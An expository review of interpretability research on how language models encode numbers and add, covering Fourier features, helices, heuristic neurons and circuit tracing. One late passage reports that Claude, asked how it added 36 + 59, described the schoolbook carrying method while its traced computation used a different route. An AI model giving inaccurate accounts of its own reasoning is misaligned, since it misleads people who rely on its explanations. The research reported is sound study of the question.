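A kappa of zero means accuracy at chance, and 100 per cent means perfect accuracy. For the last digit, a kappa of 85 per cent corresponds to an accuracy of about 87 per cent.

| Source of the vectors | Spikes at 2, 5 and 10 | κ, period 2 | κ, period 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Yes | 96 | 85 |
| Gated DeltaNet, a recent recurrent network | Yes | 95 | 78 |
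| LSTM, an older recurrent network | Yes | Chance | Chance |
| Counts of each number in the text | Yes | Chance | Chance |

The LSTM had more power at period 10 than the transformer, even though the probe learned nothing from it.

### Why a spike is not enough

Fu and colleagues prove that this can happen, using an embedding with a single coordinate. They write each number as n = r + 10m, where r is the last digit and m counts the complete tens. For 375, r is 5 and m is 37. The embedding is

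e(n) = Ar + Bm.

The first part separates numbers by their last digit, and the second separates numbers that share a last digit. In the example, A is 5 and B is either 0.03 or 31.

| | B = 0.03 | B = 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Position of 375 | 26.11 | 1,172 |
| Position of 376 | 31.11 | 1,177 |
| Range of numbers ending in 5 | 25 to 27.97 | 25 to 3,094 |
| Range of numbers ending in 6 | 30 to 32.97 | 30 to 3,099 |
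| Best accuracy of a linear probe for the last digit | Near 100% | About 11% |

The power at period 10 is identical in both columns because it depends only on the average position for each last digit, and those averages are 5 apart whatever B is. Numbers with the same last digit form tight, separate groups when B is small, but the groups overlap almost completely when B is large.

The proof turns this into a limit on accuracy. If A is 5 and B is above 45, the numbers sit on the line in their usual order, with the last digits running from 0 to 9 again and again. A linear classifier with ten labels can cut a line into at most ten intervals. Within an interval, its label is right for one number in each full run of ten, and the cuts can add at most nine further hits. For the numbers 0 to 999, the accuracy is therefore at most

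1/10 + 9/1000 = 10.9 per cent.

Adding more numbers brings the limit arbitrarily close to chance, and increasing A makes the power arbitrarily large. The information is still there, since every number keeps its own position, but a linear probe can't extract the last digit from it.

This part of the theorem concerns the power at a period, which can be present without a visible spike. When B is 50, e(n) equals 5n, the ordinary number line. It has the same power at period 10 as the other two examples, but the neighbouring frequencies are about equally strong, so period 10 would not stand out. The example with B = 31 and the trained LSTM both have a visible spike.

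The theorem also has a converse, that a linear probe can't beat chance if there is no power at period T. In that case the groups all have the same average. The converse holds for probes that separate groups by their averages, but a cutoff can sometimes beat chance by using differences in spread, which the proof doesn't cover. For example, if one group sits at −1 and 1, and both members of the other sit at 0, a cutoff at 0.5 classifies three of the four correctly.

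Real embeddings have many dimensions, so a probe can look for a direction in which the groups separate well. The best available separation is the largest value, over all directions v, of

(vᵀS_B v) / (vᵀS_W v),

where S_B describes how the averages of the groups vary and S_W how numbers vary within a group. For period 10, this value was about a hundred times smaller in the LSTM than in the transformer, because much more of the variation within groups hid the periodic signal. The Fourier spectrum cannot reveal this, since it adds up the power over all directions.

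### What the training text contributes

To find out what makes the remainders readable, Fu and colleagues trained the same transformer on altered text or restricted the input it could use. The spikes at 2, 5 and 10 remained after every change, but the probe's results did not always hold.

| Training condition | κ, period 10 |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 85.4 |
| At most 8 numbers can interact | 77.2 |
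| Text cut into windows of 64 tokens | 72.0 |
| At most 2 numbers can interact | 53.0 |
| Windows of 8 tokens | 51.7 |
| Windows of 4 tokens | 47.4 |
| No numbers can interact | 45.0 |
| Windows of 2 tokens | 40.6 |
| Numbers replaced by a sequence of numbers from other documents | 28.8 |
| Every number replaced at random, with overall frequencies kept | Chance |

The last row shows that frequencies are enough to produce the spikes but don't help in reading the remainder. The words near a number and the other numbers near it also matter. "About", for instance, is probably more common before 50 than before 47. When the model could use only nearby words and never two numbers together, kappa still reached 45.0. When Fu and colleagues kept realistic sequences of numbers but moved them into unrelated text, kappa was 28.8.

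They then trained two of these models further on addition with six and nine digits. The model first trained on unchanged text learned much faster than the one first trained on text with random numbers. Readable remainders may have helped, but replacing the numbers at random also removes everything else a model could learn about numbers from the text, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the remainders.

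### Architecture and optimiser

The optimiser, the rule for adjusting weights during training, also affected kappa. The transformer reached a kappa of 85.4 at period 10 with an optimiser called Muon, compared with 72.1 with the more common AdamW. Gated DeltaNet also did better with Muon (77.8 against 69.7), but Mamba-2, another recent recurrent design, did slightly better with AdamW (80.1 against 76.7).

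The LSTM stayed near chance with either 4 or 12 layers, so its failure had little to do with its size. Adding residual connections like a transformer's raised its kappa to 85 at period 2 and 39 at period 10. Word2vec and PPMI, two classical ways of building word vectors from neighbouring words, reached 29.3 and 27.1 on the same text.

In the transformer, the power at each period and the probe's accuracy rose smoothly during training, without the sudden jump seen in grokking. Fu and colleagues suggest this is because a model that keeps seeing new text has no fixed set of examples to memorise first.

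Large pre-trained models do much better than these small ones. In eight models from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, kappa was at least 98 for periods 2, 5 and 10. For period 7, it was at or near chance in every model except DeepSeek-V3, where it reached 84. A number's remainder modulo 7 depends on all its digits, so a code for the last digit is not enough to determine it. Fu and colleagues do not explain why the largest model represents these remainders.

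### Learning the periods from addition alone

Fu and colleagues also trained transformers from scratch on addition alone, with no text that could bias them toward ten. The result depended on how the tokenizer split the numbers.

In one experiment, the numbers had up to nine digits, in tokens of three digits each. Take 645,872 + 530,416. The last tokens add up to 872 + 416 = 1,288, but the model must output 288 and carry the 1. The next gives 645 + 530 + 1 = 1,176, so it must output 176 and carry again. Each output token is therefore a remainder modulo 1,000:

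cᵢ = (aᵢ + bᵢ + carry) mod 1000.

These models solve modular addition repeatedly, although the task is ordinary addition. With both optimisers, they developed sharp spikes for 2, 5 and 10, which all divide 1,000, and probes for these numbers were nearly perfect.

In the other experiment, both numbers and their sum were below 1,000 and each fitted in a single token, so nothing wrapped around. The probes stayed near chance for every remainder. With Muon, the spikes appeared at periods unrelated to ten. With AdamW, the model grokked from one random start but never generalised from another. Fu and colleagues trained on six-digit addition with two tokenizers, and the periods appeared with three-digit tokens but not when most numbers were single tokens, so the size of the numbers does not explain the contrast between the two experiments.

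Fu and colleagues also varied the number base used in training. Probes could read the remainders for 2, 5 and 10 after training on base 10, and for 3, 5 and 15 after training on base 15. In base 16, the spikes fell at arbitrary frequencies and the probes stayed at chance. Fu and colleagues explain this with the Chinese Remainder Theorem, since 10 and 15 split into factors with no common divisor and 16 does not. The explanation is plausible, but base 16 is the only failing case that supports it. If base-16 tokens also wrap around at a power of 16, their argument about tokens seems to imply that the remainders for 2, 4 and 8 should be readable there too.

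### Reading a mechanism from a spectrum

Fu and colleagues call it unreliable to infer modular structure from Fourier spectra, and they list the toy-network study by Nanda and colleagues among those that did so. The criticism hardly affects that study's conclusion, because Nanda and colleagues also found the rotated point in the neurons and tested the effect of removing individual frequencies. It matters more for pre-trained models, because even an embedding that records only how common each number is would be expected to show spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10.

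The same problem affects one argument for universal number representations. Štefánik and colleagues found that the 63 strongest frequencies in the number embeddings were identical across eight models from the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi 4 families, but they found no such agreement for random word pieces. However, all these models learned from text in which round numbers are common, which could explain the similar spectra. The researchers also recovered the exact values of unseen numbers, which is much stronger evidence because those values can't be worked out from how often numbers appear in text.

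Being able to read remainders from a model's representations of numbers shows only that a later layer could use them. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues, 2025) gives more direct evidence of use. It reports that the precision of a model's number embeddings explains a large part of its errors in elementary arithmetic, and that adjusting the embeddings towards the wave pattern can reduce those errors. This links the pattern to correct answers but doesn't identify how the model adds, because many procedures could benefit from more precise inputs.

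## Do pre-trained models add by rotating numbers on circles?

A model that represents numbers as points on circles could add them by adding their angles, as the toy networks do. It could also use the circles in some other way, or not use them for addition at all. To find out which, researchers first had to locate the part of the network that computes the sum.

### Where the sum appears

Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, looked for it mainly in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers. They asked questions such as "How much is 25 plus 7?", covering all four basic operations, and put two solved examples before each question. They saved the output of one attention layer or MLP at one position and patched it into a run on a question with different numbers. If r is the answer to the question that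 supplied the patch, and r′ the answer to the question that received it, their measure of the patch's effect is

IE = ½ [ (P\*(r) − P(r)) / P(r) + (P(r′) − P\*(r′)) / P\*(r′) ],

where P is a probability before the patch and P\* the same probability after it. A patch that raises r from 1 to 3 per cent and lowers r′ from 80 to 40 per cent scores ½(2 + 1) = 1.5.

Patches had large effects in the first layer's MLP at the positions of the two numbers, and at the last position in the attention of layers 11 to 18 and the MLPs around layer 20. This suggests that attention carries the numbers to the end of the prompt and the late MLPs calculate the result, though the late MLPs could also have been passing the numbers on. Stolfo and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with pairs of questions that have the same answer, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. Patching a component that carries the numbers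 should still have an effect, while patching one that carries only the result should have almost none.

The late MLPs lost most of their effect. The attention layers kept the same profile, with the largest effect in layer 13 both times. The table shows the share of the effect of all MLPs (on a logarithmic scale) that came from those at the last position in the second half of the network.

| Model | Different answers | Same answer |
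|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 40.2% | 4.4% |
| GPT-J, numbers written as words | 27.8% | 4.5% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 43.2% | 5.8% |
| LLaMA 7B | 36.1% | 7.5% |
| Goat (LLaMA fine-tuned on arithmetic) | 33.5% | 7.4% |

The late MLPs mattered much less when GPT-J had nothing to calculate. Their share was 8.7 per cent when it only had to repeat a number from the prompt, and 4.2 per cent when it had to recall a fact, such as the country whose capital is Paris. GPT-2 divides the work similarly when it compares years. Stolfo and colleagues located the calculation but did not explain how the MLPs do it.

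### An estimate plus a last digit

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, proposed an answer based on GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers. They fine-tuned it on sums of two numbers up to 260, phrased in five ways, until it got 99.74 per cent of unseen questions right. One phrasing was "Put together 15 and 93", for which the answer is 108.

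With the logit lens, the model's best guess in layers 20 to 30 was seldom right but often within 10 of the answer. The lens was then applied to individual layers on a problem whose answer was 108. Most MLPs raised the scores of all numbers near 108, while other layers raised the scores of all numbers with a certain residue. For example, the MLP in layer 33 raised even numbers' scores, and the attention in layer 40 raised the scores of numbers with the same residues as 108 modulo 5 and 10.

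A Fourier transform of the scores for the numbers 0 to 520 separates these two patterns. Slow waves, with periods longer than about 10, make up the estimate of the answer's size. The fast waves that stand out have periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10, and they carry the residues. (A wave of period 2.5 repeats every five whole numbers, so it also helps with the residue modulo 5.) The estimate can be rough, because 108 is still the nearest number ending in 8 as long as the error is less than 5.

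To test this, Zhou and colleagues filtered each layer's output. They replaced it with the closest vector that adds either no fast waves or no slow waves to the number scores, then measured accuracy again.

| Waves removed | From attention | From MLPs | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Fast | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

The errors changed as the proposal predicts. Without slow waves from the MLPs, the model usually got the last digit right but missed the answer by 10, 50 or 100. Without fast waves from attention, its wrong answers were off by less than 6. When Zhou and colleagues kept only the wave of period 2, the model still got whether the answer was odd or even right 99.6 per cent of the time.

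They conclude that the MLPs mainly approximate the size and attention mainly determines the residues. This seems to conflict with the finding that MLPs produce the result, but the filter may explain some of the difference because it removes only the waves that a layer adds directly to the number scores. An MLP could compute a residue and write it in directions that the output matrix does not map to number scores, and a later attention layer could then convert it into scores.

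### What pre-training contributes

The same network did worse when Zhou and colleagues trained it on the same sums from random weights. It reached only 94.44 per cent accuracy, although it went through the data 500 times instead of 50. Its scores had no periodic pattern, and every prediction was within 2 of the right answer, so it had learned to estimate the sum but not to reliably get the last digit right.

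The toy networks, by contrast, develop circles when trained from random weights, probably because their sums wrap around, unlike those Zhou and colleagues used. Fu and colleagues likewise found no readable residues in a transformer trained only on sums that don't wrap around.

When trained from random weights, GPT-2 small did even worse, with 53.95 per cent accuracy. Zhou and colleagues then gave it the number embeddings of the pre-trained model, froze them, and trained everything else from scratch. Its accuracy rose to 100 per cent with each of five random starts, and it learned much faster. Pre-training therefore gives the embeddings something that makes exact addition easier to learn.

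Zhou and colleagues identify this as the Fourier features because the embeddings have spikes at periods of 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. Spikes alone are weak evidence, as the previous section showed. Residues modulo 2, 5 and 10 can in fact be read from GPT-2's embeddings, but so can the order of the numbers, and random embeddings contain neither. Separating the two contributions would require removing only the periodic part of the embeddings.

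### Is the mechanism a product of fine-tuning?

GPT-2 XL had been fine-tuned on 27,400 sums before Zhou and colleagues analysed it, so its method may come from that fine-tuning rather than from ordinary text. Fine-tuning can change where a model calculates. When Stolfo and colleagues gave Pythia 2.8B questions with three numbers, the late MLPs' share of the effect was 13.5 per cent. After they fine-tuned the model on such questions, the share rose to 24.7 per cent and accuracy reached about 40 per cent.

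Zhou and colleagues therefore also tested GPT-J and Phi-2 without fine-tuning, using four solved examples in the prompt. The scores had spikes at nearly the same periods as in GPT-2 XL. GPT-J's wrong answers were off by a multiple of 10 in 93 per cent of cases, and Phi-2's in 73 per cent. The figure was 100 per cent for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, whose internal vectors were not public, and 87 per cent for PaLM-2.

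These results fit the proposal but don't establish it. Zhou and colleagues report no filtering experiments on the untuned models, so it is unclear whether those models need the waves. Errors that are multiples of 10 also fit any method that treats digits separately, including the column addition people do on paper.

### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, avoided this problem by studying GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B without fine-tuning them. Of all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, GPT-J got 80.5 per cent right, Pythia 77.2 per cent and Llama 98.0 per cent.

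In GPT-J, they examined the vectors for single numbers after the first layer. A Fourier transform had spikes at periods of 2, 5 and 10. The main direction of variation was roughly a straight line from 0 to 99, with a sharp break at 100, which suggests that GPT-J represents three-digit numbers differently. They combined the line and the circles in one formula:

helix(a) = C × B(a),

where B(a) is a list of nine values:

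- the number a itself
- cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for each of the periods T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

The matrix C sets the direction and size of each part in the model's vector. A line and one circle make an ordinary helix, shaped like a spiral staircase, but here four circles share one line. Kantamneni and Tegmark included period 100 partly because its wave was large and partly because people write numbers in base ten.

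To fit the helix, they reduced the model's vectors at the position of a to 100 dimensions, found C by linear regression, and converted the result back to full size. Then they tested the fit by patching. If the prompt is 12 + 38, for example, they replace GPT-J's vector at the position of the 12 with the fitted helix for 47, and measure how much the score of 85, the answer to 47 + 38, goes up. The formula greatly simplifies the original vector, so the patch only works if the formula keeps the information that GPT-J uses to add.

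The table compares the helix with other simplifications on several tasks in GPT-J. It gives the largest rise each simplification produced in any layer, as a percentage of the largest rise from patching in the whole original vector. "Nine components" means the nine directions in which the vectors vary most, which makes it a demanding comparison for any formula with nine terms.

| Task | Helix | Circles only | Nine components | Polynomial |
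|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 86% | 82% | 74% | 37% |
| a − 23 | 95% | 88% | 83% | 39% |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 83% | 78% | 96% | 83% |
| a × 1.5 | 66% | 62% | 85% | 62% |
| a modulo 2 | 113% | 114% | 102% | 90% |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 68% | 65% | 71% | 44% |

Leaving out the line makes addition only slightly worse, which makes sense because the circle of period 100 already separates all numbers from 0 to 99. The helix does worse than the nine components on division, multiplication and the equation, so the vectors probably contain other structure that those tasks use.

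Several checks make it unlikely that the formula fits only because it is flexible. It still worked when Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted it on 80 per cent of the numbers and patched with the other 20 per cent, but not when they shuffled the order of the numbers before fitting. Removing the helix's dimensions from GPT-J damaged addition about as much as removing the whole vector. The helix also beat the other formulas in most of the tests on Pythia and Llama.

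Kantamneni and Tegmark think a model would use circles for accuracy, even though adding on a line sounds simpler. They fitted a line to GPT-J's number vectors and added numbers by adding their positions on it. The line fitted well, with an R² of 0.997, but for answers below 100, the number nearest the summed position was correct less than 20 per cent of the time. GPT-J itself was correct more than 80 per cent of the time.

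### The Clock proposal, with 47 + 38

Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that GPT-J adds by a version of the Clock, in four steps:

1. It represents a and b as helices at their own positions.
2. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the last position.
3. MLPs 14 to 18 turn them into the helix of a + b, with some help from attention heads.
4. MLPs 19 to 27 and a few heads convert that helix into scores for the possible answers.

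For 47 + 38, the third step would work like this on each part of the helix:

| Part of the helix | 47 | 38 | Combined | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Period 2 | 180° | 0° | 180° | The answer is odd |
| Period 5 | 144° | 216° | 360°, or 0° | It is a multiple of 5 |
| Period 10 | 252° | 288° | 540°, or 180° | It ends in 5 |
| Period 100 | 169.2° | 136.8° | 306° | Its last two digits are 85 |
| Line | 47 | 38 | 85 | Its size is about 85 |

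The units digits add up to 15, which wraps around the period-10 circle to 5. The tens digit comes from the period-100 circle and the line, not from carrying a 1 over from the units.

If the fourth step worked exactly as in the toy network, each candidate c would get a score of cos(2π(85 − c)/T) from each circle. With equal weights, the scores would be:

| Candidate | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 100 | Sum |
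|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| 84 | −1.00 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| 80 | −1.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.95 | −0.05 |
| 75 or 95 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 3.81 |
| 185 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 |

The circles can't distinguish 85 from 185, so the model needs the line or something else to tell them apart. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that late neurons often add waves of period 200 to the scores, and suggest that these waves separate the numbers below 100 from those above.

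The closest wrong answers below 100 are 75 and 95, and GPT-J's mistakes follow this pattern. Of its wrong numerical answers, 45.7 per cent were 10 too low and 27.9 per cent were 10 too high. Answers that were 10 too low were not significantly more common when the units digits added up to 10 or more, which is evidence against a failure to carry as the cause. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the errors arise in the conversion into scores, where the strongest wave most often has a period of 10. A general preference for smaller numbers would explain why GPT-J's errors are more often too low than too high.

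### The evidence inside GPT-J

At the last position, the helices of a, b and a + b together fit GPT-J's vectors well. In some layers, a fit using only the nine terms of helix(a + b) did better under patching than one using the 27 directions of greatest variation.

Kantamneni and Tegmark then sorted the components by the information they carry. They compared each component's total effect under ordinary patching with its direct effect on the output under path patching. A component that computes something for later layers to use should have mostly indirect effects.

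Twenty of the 448 attention heads accounted for 83.9 per cent of the effect of all heads. Eleven of them attend to the two numbers and pass their helices to later MLPs. Five, mostly in layers 24 to 26, take helix(a + b) from earlier MLPs and write it to the output. The other four, in layers 15 to 18, carry all three helices. When the researchers replaced each head's output with the helices assigned to it, the 20 heads kept almost 80 per cent of their effect.

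Eleven MLPs accounted for 95 per cent of the effect of all MLPs. From layer 14 to layer 18, helix(a + b) fits their outputs increasingly well, and most of their effect passes through later components. From layer 19 onwards, the fit gets worse and more of their effect goes directly to the model's output. Kantamneni and Tegmark interpret this change as the model switching from building the answer's helix to reading from it.

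About 1 per cent of the neurons, 4,587 in all, were enough for GPT-J to solve 80 per cent of the sums with every other neuron set to its average. The researchers described each neuron's input, before its activation function, with the formula

N(a, b) = Σₜ cₜt + Σₜ Σ_T c_Tt cos(2π(t − d_Tt)/T),

where t stands for a, b and a + b in turn, T is 2, 5, 10 or 100, and the constants c and d are fitted separately for each neuron. Using these formulas in place of the real inputs kept about 75 per cent of the performance. Before layer 19 the neurons mostly respond to waves in a and b, and after it to waves in a + b.

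### The missing step

The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 have to do something that adding vectors cannot. On the period-10 circle, 47 is at (−0.31, −0.95) and 38 is at (0.31, −0.95). Adding the two gives (0, −1.90), which points to 270 degrees, halfway between them. But 85 belongs at 180 degrees. The toy network's trigonometric identities get there by multiplying coordinates:

cos: (−0.31)(0.31) − (−0.95)(−0.95) ≈ −1

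sin: (−0.95)(0.31) + (−0.31)(−0.95) = 0

The Pizza method gets there too, by doubling the angle of the midpoint, because twice 270 is 540, a full turn plus 180 degrees.

Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that GPT-J uses identities like these, but they could not find the multiplication in the network. They know the inputs and outputs of these MLPs, but these would be the same for the Clock and the Pizza. A large set of neurons that each recognise certain ranges or residues, as in the rules of thumb that Nikankin and colleagues propose, might also produce the same output. The presence of helix(a + b) does not show which method GPT-J uses either. If GPT-J represents answers in the same form as the numbers in the prompt, any procedure that gets the sum right should produce that helix.

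The evidence is weaker still for Llama. Patching in the helix of a works well there, but helix(a + b) fits the last position much less well than in GPT-J and Pythia. Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that Llama may use other algorithms because its MLPs are gated, so each neuron multiplies two different readings of its input. This explanation is slightly odd, since the identities require multiplication. In a blog post also called *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni writes that language models probably use several algorithms coupled together.

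Feucht and colleagues have since found clearer signs of circles in Llama's sums. They used distributed alignment search to patch the two numbers separately at the last position just before layer 18's MLP, and the sum just after it. They trace the addition to 28 neurons in that MLP. They also moved the sum's points on circles with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 to the positions of a different number, and the model's output shifted towards that number. But they had to make the circles ten times their normal size, which they take as a sign that the circles alone may not override the rest of the computation.

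### How closely does this match the toy network?

The table sets the steps of the toy algorithm beside the evidence from pre-trained models.

| Step | Toy network | Pre-trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Put each number on circles | Yes | Yes, with a line as well; patching supports it in all three models |
| Bring both numbers to the last position | Attention does this and some of the multiplication | Attention does this in GPT-J; no one has shown that it multiplies |
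| Multiply the coordinates | Fitted in the neurons, though researchers dispute whether this is a true Clock | Not shown |
| Hold the point for a + b | Yes | Good evidence in GPT-J and Pythia, weaker in Llama |
| Score each candidate by its position on the circles | Yes, with a simple formula | Partly; the scores are periodic, but not simple waves |

The last row needs explaining. In the toy network, each circle adds one simple wave to the scores. *The Discrete-Log Clock* gives the same scoring formula for a network trained on modular multiplication, once each number is replaced by its discrete logarithm, which turns multiplication into addition. In GPT-J, a neuron in a late layer often adds waves of the same period as those it responds to, but Kantamneni and Tegmark could not describe these patterns well with simple trigonometric functions.

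The circles also have different periods. GPT-J's periods all divide 100, so each circle carries information about decimal digits, whereas the toy network's periods, such as 113/14 (about 8.1), don't correspond to decimal digits. The toy network also doesn't need a line to represent size, because a remainder modulo 113 has no size beyond its place on the circle.

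## Is their arithmetic an algorithm or a set of rules of thumb?

Kantamneni and Tegmark could not find the step in which GPT-J combines the circles of two numbers into the circles of their sum. There may be no single such step if Nikankin and colleagues are right that a language model calculates with many separate neurons, each of which responds to a simple numerical pattern and slightly raises the scores of the answers that fit it. They call this a "bag of heuristics" and place it between an algorithm and a memorised table of answers.

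### How Llama gets from 226 − 68 to 158

The experiments used Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B, Pythia 6.9B and GPT-J, without fine-tuning. Each prompt contains only two numbers, an operator and an equals sign, as in "226 − 68 =". Solved examples were left out so that the circuit would contain only parts involved in arithmetic. The experiments covered all four basic operations, with the results of division rounded down, and the search for the circuit used prompts that the model got right. The details below are for Llama 3 8B, but the other models gave similar results.

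The circuit consists of the MLPs and a few attention heads. Six heads were enough for addition, subtraction and division, while multiplication needed 20. Of the three heads used in every operation, one copies the first number to the last position, one copies the operator, and one copies the second number. The circuit's faithfulness averaged 0.96 across the four operations and was lowest for multiplication, at 0.90.

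A probe could reliably read the correct answer only at the last position, and only from layer 16 onwards, so the MLPs in those layers probably produce it. Nikankin and colleagues patched the neurons in these MLPs one at a time and found that very few had a large effect. Keeping the 200 most influential neurons in each layer, about 1.5 per cent, and setting the others to their average activations was enough for high faithfulness. Roughly 45 per cent of the important neurons for each operation are specific to it.

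### What the neurons respond to

For each important neuron, they plotted its activation against both numbers in the prompt. Many of the plots showed patterns that a person can name:

- **Range.** The neuron fires when one of the numbers, or the answer, lies within a certain interval. Neuron 12,439 in layer 24 fires for subtractions with answers between 150 and 180.
- **Remainder.** It fires when a number or the answer has a certain remainder. One neuron fires when the answer to a subtraction is a multiple of 8.
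- **Digit pattern.** It fires when certain digits are in certain places. One neuron for addition fires when the answer's tens digit is 6, and most strongly promotes numbers such as 164, 163 and 464.
- **Identical numbers.** It fires when both numbers are the same. In subtraction, such neurons promote 0.
- **Several results.** In division only, a neuron may promote two to four unrelated answers.

Some neurons respond to both numbers together and directly raise the scores of matching answers. Nikankin and colleagues call these direct heuristics. In what they call indirect heuristics, a neuron responds to only one number, and its output often carries information for later layers instead of raising the scores of plausible answers.

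A direct heuristic does not have to identify the answer by itself. In an invented example, four neurons fire for 226 − 68, and each adds one point to every answer that fits its pattern.

| Pattern | 148 | 157 | 158 | 168 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between 150 and 180 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Even | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Last digit is 8 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Tens digit is 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 |

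Nikankin and colleagues classified the neurons with a program. For a pattern such as "the answer is between 150 and 180", it lists all the prompts that fit, then lists the same number of prompts on which the neuron is most active. The neuron matches the pattern if the two lists share at least 60 per cent of their prompts. For direct heuristics, the program first multiplies the activation by the score that the neuron's output direction gives to the correct answer, so a neuron that is active on the right prompts but promotes the wrong numbers does not match.

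The program matched 91 per cent of the 3,200 top neurons for each operation to at least one pattern. But the test is much stricter for narrow patterns than for broad ones. Half of all prompts have an even first number, so an unrelated neuron should overlap with that pattern by about 50 per cent. An interval of ten numbers covers only about 3 per cent of the prompts, so a 60 per cent overlap with it is very unlikely to be chance. Nikankin and colleagues wrote the list of patterns themselves after looking at the plots, and they acknowledge that this may impose human categories on the model.

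### Removing the heuristics

If the classification is right, removing the neurons for one pattern should mainly lower accuracy on the prompts that fit it. To test this, Nikankin and colleagues took, for each pattern, 100 correctly answered prompts that fit it and 100 that did not, and set the pattern's neurons to zero. Accuracy on the fitting prompts fell by 29 per cent on average, from an initial 95 per cent, and fell less on the others.

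They give two reasons why the fall was not larger. Some neurons do not activate on prompts that fit their pattern, and every prompt activates several kinds of heuristic, so the remaining ones can still produce the answer. In a second test, they therefore chose which neurons to remove separately for each prompt. For 226 − 68, that would mean removing neurons for even first numbers, for answers between 150 and 180, and for any other pattern that fits. Removing these neurons reduced accuracy much more than removing the same number whose patterns did not fit the prompt.

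They also looked for the cause of the model's mistakes. With numbers up to 300, Llama 3 8B gets 97 per cent of additions right, 96 per cent of subtractions, 84 per cent of multiplications and 92 per cent of divisions. They compared 50 prompts the model answered correctly with 50 it got wrong. The ones it got wrong had more matching neurons on average, so the mistakes do not seem to come from having too few heuristics for those prompts. However, the neurons together added slightly less to the correct answer's score than they did on the prompts it got right. The difference was small, so it is at best a partial explanation.

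### Two routes to 36 + 59

Researchers at Anthropic found a similar combination of rules in Claude 3.5 Haiku, its small model from 2024. They replaced the model's MLPs with a wider network of easier-to-interpret units, similar to the transcoders used on GPT-2, and traced the units that led to the answer to 36 + 59.

The model adds 36 and 59 along two parallel routes. One estimates the size of the sum: units that respond to numbers near 36 and near 60 activate a unit for sums near 92. The other finds the last digit: units for a last digit of 6 and a last digit of 9 activate a unit for that pair, which in turn activates a unit for sums ending in 5. The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct answer. Zhou and colleagues had proposed that GPT-2 XL also computes a rough size and an exact last digit separately.

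Suppressing the units for the 6 in 36 disrupted the last-digit route but left the estimate mostly intact. Claude answered 98, as it would if it kept the tens digit and added 9 + 9 in the units. Suppressing the units for the 9 didn't quite fit this pattern, since it gave 91, whereas 6 + 6 would have given 92.

The unit for the pair 6 and 9 acts like one entry in an addition table, and there is a mathematical reason why a model needs such entries. Suppose that a neuron receives one contribution from each number, g(a) + h(b), and fires when the total is positive. If it fires for both 6 + 9 and 7 + 8, which end in 5, then

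[g(6) + h(9)] + [g(7) + h(8)] > 0.

The same four terms can be regrouped as

[g(6) + h(8)] + [g(7) + h(9)] > 0.

At least one of these two brackets must be positive, so the neuron also fires for 6 + 8 or 7 + 9, and neither sum ends in 5. A single neuron of this kind therefore cannot fire for every pair whose sum ends in 5 and for no others. The model can instead use one set of neurons to detect particular pairs and another to combine the results. This limit does not strictly apply to Llama's neurons, because they multiply two values computed from their input.

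The entry for 6 and 9 is memorised in the sense that it covers only one pair of digits, but Claude can also apply it to problems that are not written as sums. In one citation, Claude had to predict the publication year of volume 36 of a journal whose first volume appeared in 1960. The answer is 1959 + 36 = 1995, and the unit for 6 and 9 was active. When the researchers replaced it with the unit for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

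When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it described the method taught in schools, which is to add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. The trace for the longer prompt contained the same units as before and nothing like that procedure. The researchers suggest that Claude learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add through a different process. A model's description of its method is therefore poor evidence about the method.

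### Separate neurons for units, tens and hundreds

In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) propose a more orderly structure, in which different groups of MLP neurons produce the units, tens and hundreds digits of an answer, even in models that write the whole number as one token. "Modular" in the title refers to these separate groups, not to arithmetic with remainders.

They ran 1,000 additions and 1,000 subtractions of three-digit numbers through Llama 3 8B and 70B, OLMo 2 7B and Gemma 2 9B. For each neuron, they measured how well its activation distinguishes between the single-digit problems at one digit position. For example, 157 + 431 and 237 + 361 both contain 7 + 1 in the units, so a neuron for the units should respond similarly to both. Neurons that score above a chosen threshold form the group for that position.

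To test the groups, they copied activations from one sum (the source) into another (the original). For example, the original might be 123 + 456 = 579 and the source 123 + 562 = 685. Copying only the units group should then give 575, only the tens group 589, and only the hundreds group 679. The table shows how often the model's answer on addition problems changed to exactly the predicted number.

| Model | Units | Tens | Hundreds |
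|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 51% | 33% | 68.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 24% | 15% | 33.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 44% | 54% | 51.5% |

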